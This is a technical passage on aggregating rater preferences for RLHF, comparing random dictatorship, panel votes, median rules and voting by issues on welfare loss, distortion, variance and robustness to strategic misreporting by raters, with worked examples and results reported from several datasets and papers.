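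The bound holds because the drawn rater's ideal model is at least as good for that rater as the welfare-maximizing model, so it can lower average welfare only to the extent that the average weights differ from that rater's. If feature differences have an average size of 1 and every rater's weights lie within 0.1 of the average, the draw lowers average welfare by at most 0.1.

The bound can be far above the actual loss. In the example with two queries, it allows a loss of 1.0, but the actual loss is 0.05. It also counts differences between raters that cause no loss. If one rater's weights are twice another's, both have the same ideal model and it doesn't matter which of them the system draws, but the bound is still positive. A developer who has fitted the raters' preferences can calculate the loss directly.

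### Preferences as distances

Much of the research on voting rules places raters and options in a common space and uses the distance between a rater and the chosen option to measure how poorly the option suits that rater. The distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. A rule's distortion is the highest possible ratio of its expected total distance to the lowest total distance any option could achieve, so the best possible distortion is 1.

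In this setting, the loss from a random dictatorship stays within a constant factor however many raters there are. Anshelevich and Postl prove in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (2015) that with k equally weighted raters the distortion is at most 3 − 2/k. Let o be the option with the lowest total cost, and suppose the system draws rater i. Another rater j can reach i's favorite by going first to o, then to i, and then to the favorite. The last leg is no longer than i's distance to o, so

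j's cost ≤ (j's distance to o) + 2 × (i's distance to o).

Suppose each rater's cost is their distance from the chosen response, and let o be the response with the lowest total cost. If random dictatorship draws rater i from the k raters, it chooses i's favorite response, so i's cost is at most their distance to o. By the triangle inequality, every other rater's cost is at most their own distance to o plus twice i's distance to o. Averaged over the k equally likely draws, the total cost is therefore at most 3 − 2/k times the lowest total cost.

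An example with ten raters shows that the limit is exact. Suppose options y and z are two units apart, nine raters are at y, and the tenth is halfway between and leans very slightly toward z. The raters' total distance is 1 from y and 19 from z. The draw picks z one time in ten, so the expected total distance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.8, which is 3 − 2/10 times the total for y.

Rules that don't use chance can't guarantee a distortion below 3, and *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) proves that 3 is achievable. The draw's advantage over the best such rule is therefore small and disappears as the number of raters grows. The draw does better when raters clearly prefer their favorites. If each rater's favorite is at most α times as far from them as their second choice, the upper limit on the draw's distortion falls to 2 + α − 2/k, which is 2.3 for ten raters and α = 0.5.

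*Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019) reports that no truthful randomized rule can beat 3. For rules based on rankings, this follows from the corollary that leaves only random dictatorship. Suppose all raters rank x first. They might all stand exactly at x, in which case x costs nothing, and any chance of picking another option makes the cost ratio infinite. A rule with finite distortion must therefore respect unanimity, so with three or more options a strategyproof one must be a random dictatorship. (The corollary applies here because distances can represent any utilities, provided they are long enough.)

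Equal weights are also best in this setting. If one rater has more weight than the others, placing that rater halfway between y and z in the example raises the expected cost above 3 − 2/k.

A developer who doesn't need strategyproofness can get a lower distortion. The SmartDictatorship rule from *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* uses only first choices, like the ballot draw, but sets the probabilities differently. Its distortion is 3 − 2/m with m options, or about 2.33 with three. When there are at least three options and more raters than options, this is lower than the distortion of every random dictatorship, so some rater must be able to manipulate the rule.

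Rules that use full rankings can do better still. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (2026) cites work that reduced the distortion of randomized rules to 2.1441. Little further improvement is possible, because Charikar and Ramakrishnan (2021), in *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice*, prove that no randomized rule can guarantee less than about 2.11 when the number of options is large. According to *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), no randomized rule can guarantee less than 2 even when everyone is on a single line. Requiring strategyproofness in this setting therefore raises the worst-case distortion from a little over 2 to about 3.

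The loss in the ten-rater example looks much less severe when measured this way. Subtracting every reward from 1.4 turns the rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 into distances of 0.4, 0.5 and 1.4, which are the shortest that satisfy the triangle inequality. The total distance is then 5 for the shared answer and 13 for each private favorite, so the draw gives 2.6 times the minimum. In the case of one rater against nine, the ratio is at most 1.05.

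A developer can make any of these ratios look better or worse by moving the zero point. Adding 1 to every reward in the ten-rater example raises the approximation ratio from 11% to 58%. The difference in mean welfare stays at 0.8, so it's a safer basis for comparing methods, provided the developer knows what a unit of reward is worth.

### Losses measured in four datasets

Worst cases don't tell a developer how much a draw would cost with real raters. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated this from the four datasets to which they had fitted people's preferences:

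- Kidney allocation: respondents chose which of two patients should receive a kidney.
- Food distribution: 19 stakeholders of the charity 412 Food Rescue chose between possible recipients of donated food.
- Moral Machine: participants in a large online study of trolley problems chose which of two groups to save. The analysis kept people with 100 to 500 responses and screened out bots.
- Community Alignment: 2,387 annotators compared language model answers. They come from a dataset of over 200,000 judgments by more than 3,000 people in five countries, and each had given at least 20 responses.

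Wojtowicz and colleagues worked out each person's ideal model from the fitted weights and assumed that a deployed system would face the same queries as the participants. They then compared mean welfare under a random dictatorship, with each person equally likely to be chosen, to the highest mean welfare any model could achieve. They used a coin flip as the baseline for both.

They also calculated the average majority margin, which is the gap between the shares of people who favor each answer, averaged over queries. It is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if every query splits the group evenly. A vote of 80% to 20% has a margin of 0.60.

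| Dataset | Average majority margin | Loss if every query mattered equally | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | at least 34% | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | at least 40% | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 0.52 | at least 48% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | at least 59% | 41.8% |

The third column follows from a formula for the loss. Call the answer with the higher total welfare the better answer, and let a query's stake be the difference in total welfare between its two answers. When a share v of the raters favors the better answer, the draw achieves 2v − 1 of the possible gain over a coin flip on that query. Over all queries,

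share of welfare lost = 1 − stake-weighted average of (2v − 1).

If every query had equal stakes, the loss would be at least 1 minus the average majority margin, and higher if the majority sometimes favored the worse answer. The actual losses are much smaller, so people in all four datasets agreed more on the queries where more was at stake. In the kidney data, weighting queries by their stakes raises the average margin from 0.66 to at least 0.84.

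Under the formula, a loss of 15.7% means that the draw picks the worse answer in about 8% of queries, weighted by stakes. For Moral Machine, the share is about 21%.

None of the datasets showed the extreme conflict behind Proposition 3. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on whether a feature counted for or against an option but disagreed about how much it mattered. This agreement wasn't enough to keep the welfare loss from the draw small. The food data had a lower majority margin and a larger loss than Community Alignment, where people more often also disagreed about which way a feature counted. Two people who both want to help poor recipients and avoid long deliveries can still disagree when the poorer recipient is farther away.

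Part of the measured loss also reflects how welfare is distributed. When raters choose consistently, the draw spreads welfare more evenly among people than either ordinary RLHF or the welfare-maximizing model does. But in Community Alignment, all three methods would leave some annotators worse off than a coin flip would.

To estimate how much of the loss could be recovered without making anyone worse off than under the random dictatorship, a developer could use another of Wojtowicz and colleagues' methods, which maximizes total welfare subject to a minimum for each person. The developer would set each person's minimum to their welfare under the random dictatorship, which is one of the options they suggest. The resulting gain in total welfare is the recoverable part of the loss. Deploying a model chosen this way would give raters a reason to exaggerate again, because the method depends on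 how strongly they say they feel.

The most important limit of these estimates is that every query offers only two answers, so there is no third answer to serve as a compromise. The ten-rater example can't arise on a single such query, so a model that writes its own answers could lose more from a random draw than these figures suggest.

The welfare totals also depend on comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences. In a Bradley–Terry fit, someone who chooses consistently gets larger weights than someone who wavers, even if both care equally about the outcome. The consistent person's gains and losses then count for more in the total.

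Errors in the fitted preferences can also affect the estimates. The Moral Machine fits were the least accurate of the four, so some of the disagreement in that dataset may be noise, in which case its estimated loss of 41.8% is probably too high. Assuming that utility is linear in the features seems to be less of a problem. When Wojtowicz and colleagues allowed for squared features, a welfare-maximizing model built on the linear assumption lost between 0.9% and 4.0% of the achievable welfare, far less than the draw loses.

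The link between majority margins and losses is suggestive at best, since there are only four datasets and the food data come from 19 people. Wojtowicz and colleagues resampled groups of each size 100 times to check how stable the draw's expected welfare is, but resampling can't show whether the participants resemble the people a model will serve.

The benchmark also favors the welfare-maximizing method by assuming that raters report honestly. In the earlier example with accuracy and warmth, one rater's exaggeration was enough to make such a method produce less welfare than the random draw. A developer who expects raters to exaggerate should compare the draw with what the other method would achieve on exaggerated reports.

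A developer can make the same estimate for open-ended answers. For each prompt in a test set, the developer collects candidate answers, scores them with each rater's reward model, and finds the answer with the highest mean score. The loss is that score minus the average of the mean scores of the raters' favorites. In the ten-rater example, this gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but only if the shared answer is among the candidates. Candidates drawn only from the raters' own policies may not include such a compromise, and the estimate would then be too low. Adding answers from a policy trained on the mean reward makes a good compromise more likely to be included.

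## Estimating the variance the draw adds

The welfare losses estimated so far are averages over all the raters the system might draw, and the loss from a single draw can be much larger or smaller. How much this matters depends on whether the developer draws a rater for each model, each answer or each training step.

### One draw for a model, or thousands for its answers

Suppose that 60% of equally weighted raters prefer answer y to every question on some disputed topic, and the other 40% prefer z. If the developer draws one rater for the whole model, there is a 40% chance that the minority's policy governs every answer. If the system draws a rater for each of n answers, the minority's share of them averages 40%, with a standard deviation of

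√(0.6 × 0.4 / n).

For 10,000 answers, the standard deviation is 0.49 percentage points, so the share falls between 39% and 41% about 95% of the time. Other arrangements lie between these two in variance.

| Who decides 10,000 answers | Independent draws | Standard deviation of the minority's share |
|---|---|---|
| One rater for the model | 1 | 49 points |
| A panel of 20, with one member drawn for each answer | 20 for the panel | 11 points |
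| One rater for each ten-answer conversation | 1,000 | 1.5 points |
| One rater for each answer | 10,000 | 0.49 points |

Expected welfare is the same in every row if utilities add up across answers, but different people bear the risk. With one draw for the model, everyone who shares a view wins or loses together, and the losing side has to wait for the next model. Adding more users doesn't reduce this risk. With a draw for each answer, each side gets almost exactly its share of the answers, and the risk falls on the individual user. Someone who asks the same question twice gets opposite answers 48% of the time. That hardly matters for a choice between two poems, but a user who asks once whether to see a doctor doesn't benefit from the average being correct over 10,000 answers.

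The developer can avoid the contradictions by drawing one rater for each user and keeping that rater. The raters' incentives don't change, because the draw still ignores their reports, but 40% of users always get the minority's answer. The developer could instead go through the raters in random order, so that each of ten raters decides exactly one answer in every ten. Each rater still has a 10% chance of deciding any given answer, but the random variation in the two sides' shares nearly disappears.

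### Noise in the gradient

When the system draws a rater for each training step, the average gradient stays the same and the draw only adds noise. For any one parameter, the variance of a step's gradient is

average variance within raters + variance between the raters' averages.

The within-rater part comes from the prompts and answers that the step happens to sample. The between-rater part comes from who judges them.

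Suppose two equally large groups of raters pull a parameter by +1 and −0.8. The mean pull is 0.1, and each group is 0.9 away from it, so the between-rater standard deviation is 0.9. Estimating the mean with a standard error of 0.01 takes (0.9/0.01)² = 8,100 draws, even with no other noise. After 81 draws, the standard error is 0.1, as large as the mean, so the average has the wrong sign about one time in six.

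If the within-rater standard deviation is 1.2 and the system scores m answers with each drawn rater's reward model, the variance per draw is 0.81 + 1.44/m.

| Answers scored per draw | Draws needed for a standard error of 0.01 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,500 | 22,500 |
| 4 | 11,700 | 46,800 |
| 16 | 9,000 | 144,000 |

Scoring more answers per draw reduces only the within-rater part of the variance, so the developer still needs at least 8,100 draws. The developer can use the fewest answers by drawing a new rater for each one.

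A developer who already has a reward model for each rater can remove the between-rater variance by scoring every answer with all the models and taking the weighted mean. This requires more scoring but no more generation. It also loses no protection against exaggeration, because raters can already gain by exaggerating when a reward model is drawn at each step.

The developer can measure the two parts by computing several gradients for each rater in a sample. The variance of the raters' averages overstates the between-rater part by the within-rater variance divided by the number of gradients per rater. In the example, with four gradients per rater, the averages have a variance of 1.17, and subtracting 1.44/4 = 0.36 gives the correct 0.81.

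Repeated judgments from a few people have the same limitation. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) illustrates this for model evaluation by comparing statistical tests that track each rater's behavior across items with tests that don't. For one error measure on a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, tracking raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100.

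### One label on many pairs, or many labels on few

RLHF datasets usually have one label per pair of answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per pair, but trains on only one label per pair, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

Whether this is a good use of a fixed budget depends on what the developer wants to estimate. Suppose the average pull on a parameter has a variance of 1 between pairs, and different raters' labels on the same pair have a variance of 2. If the developer collects B labels, with K per pair, the overall average has a variance of (K + 2)/B. The table shows the result for 10,000 labels, along with the error in the measured vote share on a single pair that splits raters 60/40.

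| Labels per pair | Pairs | Standard error of the average pull | Standard deviation of one pair's measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.017 | 49 points |
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.024 | 24 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.035 | 15 points |
| 100 | 100 | 0.101 | 5 points |

One label per pair is best for estimating the average, which is what a pooled reward fit uses. Several labels per pair are better if the developer needs to know how divided the raters are on particular pairs.

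Published results broadly follow this pattern, though most of them concern evaluation. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports Dorner and Hardt's finding that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, labeling new items can be better than relabeling old ones when the budget is large enough. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations with 100 to 50,000 items and 1 to 500 raters per item, which tested how reliably each design could tell two models apart. More items worked better when the score was agreement with the majority, while more raters per item, often over ten, worked better when the score depended on the full range of opinion. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind these simulations, reports that 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for every dataset on at least one measure.

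*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) provides the closest evidence for training. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset with 100 labels per item. Kohli trained models on the label shares from 3 to 100 raters per item. About ten raters gave most of the improvement in matching the human shares, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50. The number of items stayed the same, so ten raters per item required ten times as many labels as one. The baseline was the majority's label, which discards the minority, rather than one randomly chosen rater's label, which preserves the shares on average. The study therefore doesn't show that ten labels on one pair are more useful than one label on each of ten pairs.

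Too few labels per pair can also make a good system look bad. Halpern and colleagues, in their work on calibrated ensembles, prove that even an ensemble that matches the population's preferences perfectly has a measured squared error above zero when only a few raters judge each pair. For a pair that splits the population 60/40, this error averages 0.24/n with n raters, or 0.06 with four. Sampling raters adds the same error on average to every ensemble, so a developer can still compare two ensembles on the same data, but shouldn't read the total as the ensemble's own error.

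Asking the same rater about the same pair several times also lets the developer measure how strong the rater's preference is. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A with a Bradley–Terry lead of 2, and 40% prefer B with a lead of 3.5. A wins 54% of comparisons, although B's average utility is higher by 0.2. With one label per rater, the developer sees only the 54%, however many raters take part.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeats needed to find the option with the higher average utility grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the difference in average utility. Simply averaging constrained estimates of each rater's lead can take a number that grows with 1/gap². Their most economical method rests on the identity

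lead = Σ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ]/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …,

where p is the chance that the rater picks A. Since pᵏ is the chance that A wins the first k comparisons, the method can estimate each term from unbroken runs of wins. It stops after a random number of comparisons and gives longer runs extra weight to make up for stopping early. In one set of simulations, it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per rater and task. The proofs assume that a rater's repeated answers are independent, which may fail if people remember what they said.

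Random dictatorship doesn't need this information, because it uses only each rater's favorite. A developer can therefore spend most of a rater's time on new pairs and repeat just enough to check consistency. Drawing the rater before collecting labels helps more. A budget of 10,000 labels split among 100 raters lets each judge 100 pairs, but a single rater drawn in advance could judge all 10,000, if they have the time.

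### Extreme raters and a fixed menu

A random draw gives influence to every rater, including those with dangerous preferences. Suppose one rater in 1,000 would choose a harmful answer whenever a prompt allows one. If the system draws a rater for each answer, a million such prompts produce about 1,000 harmful answers, with a standard deviation of 32. The chance of at least one harmful answer in the first 1,000 of these prompts is 63%.

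Drawing raters less often doesn't lower the average number of harmful answers. Drawing one rater for the whole model gives a 0.1% chance that all million answers are harmful. Drawing a panel of 20, and then one of its members for each answer, gives a 2% chance that the panel includes at least one rater who would choose harmful answers. A single such rater would decide about 50,000 of the answers.

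The developer can remove this risk by fixing a menu of acceptable answers before anyone reports. The drawn rater then gets their favorite answer on the menu, so the method is still a random dictatorship among the acceptable answers. Raters still have no reason to misport, because no report can change the menu. An excluded answer can no longer win even if every rater likes it best, but the purpose of the menu is to rule out such answers.

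Removing extreme raters after seeing the reports is less safe. Halpern and colleagues show how to remove outliers from an ensemble of reward functions, meaning functions that disagree with the population much more often than the best single function does. If the ensemble matches the population perfectly, functions that disagree more than 11 times as often as the best one have at most 10% of the weight, and the ensemble without them has a squared error of at most 0.01. But the raters' judgments determine which functions count as outliers. If a developer applied this test to individual raters, someone near the threshold could gain by reporting milder views. The test also measures how unusual a preference is, not how harmful, so it could remove a harmless minority taste and keep a dangerous preference that many people share.

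A language model has too many possible answers to list, so in practice the menu is a filter that accepts or rejects candidates. Even a small error rate can let many harmful answers through, because the drawn rater's policy picks from whatever passes. Suppose the filter misses 1% of harmful answers. With one candidate per prompt, about 10 of the 1,000 harmful choices get through. If an extreme rater's policy can choose from 16 harmful candidates, and the filter's mistakes on them are independent, at least one passes 15% of the time, so about 150 get through. A developer should therefore test the filter on answers selected by an extreme reward model, not on typical ones.

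The menu can also be narrower on some topics than on others. Halpern and colleagues suggest that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's disagreement. They also warn that too many refusals make a model less useful and that seemingly neutral answers can hide a bias. If the menu has only one answer, the draw adds no variance, but the raters have no influence.

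### Panels that vote

Drawing several raters and combining their votes also reduces variance. In the 60/40 example, a majority vote of a randomly drawn panel gives the minority's answer with the following probabilities.

| Panel size | Chance that the minority's answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 145 | 0.7% |

The panel makes the outcome more predictable by reducing the minority's influence, which also changes the average outcome. The vote is still hard to predict when opinion is nearly even. With a 52/48 split, a panel of 145 sides with the minority almost a third of the time.

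With three or more options, the vote can also bring back a rater's reason to misreport. In the earlier example, two of the five raters rank the options a, b, c; two rank them c, b, a; and one ranks them b, a, c, with values of 0.9 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. The developer draws three of the five, picks the option that most of them rank first, and breaks ties by lot. The table shows what happens when the rater who ranks b first is among the three.

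| Other two panel members favor | Chance | Last rater votes b (honest) | Last rater votes a (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and a | 1/6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| c and c | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| a and c | 4/6 | 0.633 | 0.9 |
| **Expected utility** | | **0.572** | **0.75** |

The false vote turns a three-way tie into a win for *a*. It gains the rater 0.178 when they are on the panel, or 0.107 on average, since the draw includes them 60% of the time. Changing the voting rule can't fix this in general. If a panel's unanimous favorite always wins, the whole procedure respects unanimity, so by Gibbard's corollary it is either a random dictatorship or open to manipulation.

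When each query offers two answers and utilities add up across queries, a panel's majority vote is one of the voting-by-issues rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues prove strategyproof. In other cases, the developer can keep strategyproofness by drawing one panel member for each answer instead of combining the members' votes. With 145 members, the minority's share has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, compared with 49 for a single draw.

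In their Hard Panel experiment, Sana and colleagues pooled the panel members' judgments and didn't study misreporting. The panel's quotas covered seven attributes, including age, education and religion. They chose a lottery over panels that met these quotas by making the smallest chance any rater had of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. They also trained a "Soft Panel" model on everyone's comparisons, weighting each rater by their chance of selection.

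They compared both with a model trained on all the data without weighting it, a model trained on a US subset supplied with the dataset, and the untrained base model. An AI judge ranked the five models' answers to each of 3,000 questions five times. The table shows the results for the largest models.

| Model | Raters | Comparisons | Average number of the four rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
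| US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All data, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| Base model | – | – | 1.49 |

The order was the same for the two smaller model sizes. Sana and colleagues also prove that the Soft Panel's training loss equals the Hard Panel's loss averaged over the lottery, because each rater's loss is weighted in proportion to their chance of selection. The Soft Panel therefore removes the variance of the panel draw. But minimizing the average loss doesn't give the average of the models trained on separate panels, so the two methods can perform differently even on average.

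The Soft Panel's answers beat the unweighted model's only 52.0% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the Hard Panel's. Since both methods use the same selection chances, demographic weighting alone can't explain the Hard Panel's larger lead. The panel may have been a lucky draw. The training also differed. Every model was trained for 3,538 steps, which is about two passes through the full data but about 20 through the Hard Panel's. A shorter Hard Panel run of 2,200 steps, chosen to match the size of the other models' parameter changes, didn't change the models' ranking, but it still repeated the panel's data about 12 times.

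The published confidence intervals leave out the variation between panels because they come from resampling the judge's rankings. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that training on one panel can increase variance and suggest averaging over several. To measure this variance, a developer could train on independently drawn panels and compare the spread in the resulting models' scores with the spread between repeated runs on one panel. With five panels, the estimated standard deviation would have an error of about 35% if the scores are normally distributed.

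## Cheaper rules when preferences have a known structure

Gibbard's theorem assumes that raters can rank the options in any order. If a developer knows that some rankings never occur, a rule only has to prevent manipulation by raters with the remaining rankings, so some rules that are manipulable in general become strategyproof. Several of these rules select compromise options that random dictatorship misses.

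### The median on a line

Suppose five raters' ideal answer lengths are 100, 150, 200, 400 and 800 words. Their preferences are single-peaked if each rater prefers the closer of any two lengths on the same side of their ideal. The developer picks the median, 200 words. The rater who wants 400 words can change the median only by asking for fewer than 200, which would move it further from 400. With an average, raters could gain by exaggerating, as in the earlier example where they divided weight among accuracy, warmth and brevity.

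The median length is on average 190 words from a rater's ideal, compared with 264 for random dictatorship. It also beats every other length by majority vote. Three of the five raters want 200 words or fewer, so they prefer 200 to anything longer, and three want 200 or more, so they prefer it to anything shorter. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves this majority result for any odd number of raters. No strategyproof scheme can always pick the majority winner when raters can have any ranking.

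The developer can also add fixed ballots before taking the median. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) restates Hervé Moulin's 1980 theorem that, for n raters, the strategyproof and efficient rules that treat raters alike are exactly the medians with n − 1 fixed ballots. In Zeckhauser's example, two raters rank the options x, y, z and z, y, x, so both rankings are single-peaked on the line from x to z. With one fixed ballot for y, the median is y, and each rater gets 0.9 instead of the 0.5 they expect from a fair draw. If both raters want x, x still wins. But when their rankings are opposed, as in the example, the rule picks y even if both raters value it at only 0.4 and prefer the draw.

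A developer who gives up efficiency can use n + 1 fixed ballots. The result then always lies between the lowest and highest fixed ballots, so the developer can cap the length regardless of what the raters want.

The developer must fix the order of the options in advance, because otherwise a rater could change it by lying. The raters' true preferences must also be single-peaked. Suppose the rater who wants 800 words would, failing that, prefer the shortest possible answer. This rater gains by asking for 100 words, which lowers the median from 200 to 150.

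### Taking the median of reward weights

Raters usually care about several features at once, and the median doesn't extend to several dimensions without further assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method for this case, Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable. The method assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and works as follows:

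1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate, which contains the weights behind the rater's reports with high probability. The set is wider for features that the comparisons rarely varied.
3. Choose one set of weights from each rater's confidence set and take the median of each weight separately. Doing this for every possible choice gives a set of possible medians.
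4. Score each policy by its lowest average reward under any of these medians.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

The guarantee depends on which average feature values the available policies can achieve. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that these averages fill a hyperrectangle, a box in d dimensions, so the developer can set each feature's average anywhere between its limits without affecting the others.

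In a box, the best policy sets every feature with a positive weight to its upper limit and every feature with a negative weight to its lower limit. If the estimates are exact, only the signs of the median weights therefore matter. With an odd number of raters, the method is a majority vote on the direction of each feature. A rater who wants more warmth gains nothing by exaggerating. If the median weight on warmth is positive, warmth is already at its maximum, and if it is negative, most raters want less warmth and one larger report can't change that. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove in an appendix that the method is exactly strategyproof in this case.

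Real models face trade-offs between features, so the assumption is strong. With ten features, the box has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, and the model must be able to reach all of them, including those that combine the most detail with the fewest words. The earlier example with accuracy and warmth violates the assumption, because answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and b has (3/4, 0), so a policy can gain accuracy only by losing warmth. The table shows how one of three raters can then manipulate the medians.

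| | Accuracy weight | Warmth weight | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Second rater | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Third rater | 3 | 0.6 | 1.80 | 2.25 |
| **Medians, honest reports** | **1** | **0.6** | **0.80** | **0.75** |
| **Medians if the first rater reports (2, 0.4)** | **2** | **0.6** | **1.30** | **1.50** |

When all three raters report honestly, the method picks a, although two of them prefer b. The first rater switches the result to b by exaggerating how much they care about accuracy.

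A KL penalty also gives raters a reason to exaggerate again, because the policy then depends on the size of the median weights as well as their signs.

Even in a box, estimation errors leave some room for gain. With k raters who each judge n comparisons, the gain from lying is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

The coverage factor κ is large if some policy relies on features that the rater's comparisons barely tested. Suppose there are two features, and a policy's average on each lies between −1 and 1. If the squared difference between the two answers in a comparison averages 1 on each feature, and the differences are uncorrelated, κ is √2, or about 1.4. If that average is only 0.01 for one of the features, warmth, κ rises to about 10, and the developer needs about 50 times as many comparisons to restore the bound. Guarantees for RLHF usually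 require good coverage only of the best policy, but here the data must cover every policy, because a rater who lies might steer the system toward any of them.

For honest raters, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the welfare loss by

constant × √(d log(k/δ)/k) + constant × k × √((d + log(k/δ))/n) × coverage of the best policy.

The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and the second from estimation error. Ignoring the logarithms, doubling the number of raters reduces the first term by about 30% but doubles the second, unless each rater also judges four times as many comparisons, which raises the total eightfold.

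According to this bound, the loss disappears with enough raters and data, so the method would not be subject to the 1/k limit on strategyproof methods. But the proof in the March 2025 version assumes that the median weight approaches the mean weight as the number of raters grows. This is true if the weights are distributed symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose a feature's average can range from −1 to 1, and 60% of raters give it a weight of 1 while 40% give it −3. The median weight is 1, so the method sets the feature to its maximum however many raters take part. The mean weight is −0.6, so mean welfare is −0.6. Setting the feature to its minimum would give 0.6.

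The paper's main text reports no experiments. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave nonlinear rewards and restricted sets of policies to future work, and a developer training a language model probably has to deal with both.

### A separate vote on each query

A developer can avoid the box assumption by letting raters vote on queries instead of features. The voting-by-issues rules of Wojtowicz and colleagues do this when each query has two possible answers. The voting rule can differ between queries. For example, most topics could use a simple majority, while sensitive ones could require two-thirds, with a coin toss if neither answer reaches it. The only requirements are that extra votes never hurt an answer and that a unanimous choice wins.

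Theorem 2 in their paper states that all such rules are strategyproof and unanimous. To prove this, let a rater's stake in a query be their utility from y minus their utility from z. The rater's gain over a coin flip is the average over queries of

stake × (probability of y − 1/2).

Each vote affects only its own query's term, and an honest vote makes that term as large as the rater can make it.

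Random dictatorship is the special case in which an answer's probability equals its share of the votes. Majority voting is another, and which of the two gives higher welfare depends on how much raters value their preferred answers. Suppose six of ten raters prefer y, four prefer z, and each gets nothing from the answer they like less. The table shows total welfare when everyone values their preferred answer at 1, and when the four minority raters value theirs at 3 instead.

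| | Equal stakes | Minority's stakes three times as high |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 6 | 6 |
| Random dictatorship | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| Coin flip | 5 | 9 |
| Highest total reward (not strategyproof) | 6 | 12 |

Majority voting does better whenever the majority's answer has the higher total, which in this example means that the minority's stakes are less than 1.5 times the majority's.

Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't include majority voting in their comparison on the four datasets, but their results limit how much it could lose. When the majority favors the worse answer to a query, majority voting loses twice the possible gain over a coin flip, while drawing a rater with equal chances loses at least that gain on average. Majority voting loses nothing on other queries, so its total loss is at most twice the draw's. In the kidney data, where the draw loses 15.7%, majority voting would lose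 at most 31.4%, and it would lose nothing if the majority always favored the better answer.

Majority voting needs more labels than pooled RLHF, because a group of raters must vote on every query. If 100 raters vote on each of 10,000 queries, they cast a million votes. The developer can then fit a single Bradley–Terry model to the majority's choices and choose answers with the fitted probabilities. Under the assumptions of Theorem 3, this gives every rater the same average welfare as using the majority votes directly, either exactly or in the limit.

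Majority voting on a single query is one of Gibbard's two-option rules. Across many queries, it resembles the pair draw, since the user's prompt determines the pair and the raters vote on it. Each query has only two answers, so a unanimous favorite is always in the vote, which the pair draw does not guarantee.

The corollary that leaves only random dictatorship doesn't apply, because most rankings of whole models can't occur when utilities add up across queries. Three queries with two possible answers each, y and z, allow eight models and 40,320 ways to rank them. But a rater whose favorite model always answers y must like the model that always answers z least, which excludes most of these rankings.

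With three or more answers to a query, a rater can again gain by voting dishonestly on that query. Suppose three raters rank the answers a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. The developer holds a vote between a and b, then one between the winner and c. With honest votes, a beats b and then loses to c, the first rater's last choice. If the first rater instead votes for b in the first round, b wins both rounds, and that rater prefers b to c.

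A developer can still draw one rater for each such query, or take the median if the answers lie on a known line, such as length or degree of caution. The developer can also choose two candidate answers without looking at the raters' reports and hold a majority vote between them. This works well if both candidates are good, but the raters can't choose an answer that the developer left out.

### Accepting some inefficiency or some manipulation

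A developer who knows nothing about the raters' preferences can still favor compromises by using the pair draw some of the time and random dictatorship otherwise. With four answers, using the pair draw 20% of the time guarantees a majority winner a 10% chance of being chosen. But an answer that every rater ranks below another one can then win up to 6.7% of the time. Brandt and colleagues prove that, with at least four options and five raters, only mixtures of these two rules achieve the best possible trade-off among strategyproof rules that treat all raters alike and all options alike.

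The trade-off gets worse as the number of options grows. In the earlier example with ten raters and eleven answers, using the pair draw half the time raises mean welfare from 0.10 to 0.17 when raters have private favorites but share a good second choice. When they all share a favorite, it lowers mean welfare from 1 to 0.59. The mixture therefore raises mean welfare across all prompts only if more than about 85% of them are of the first kind.

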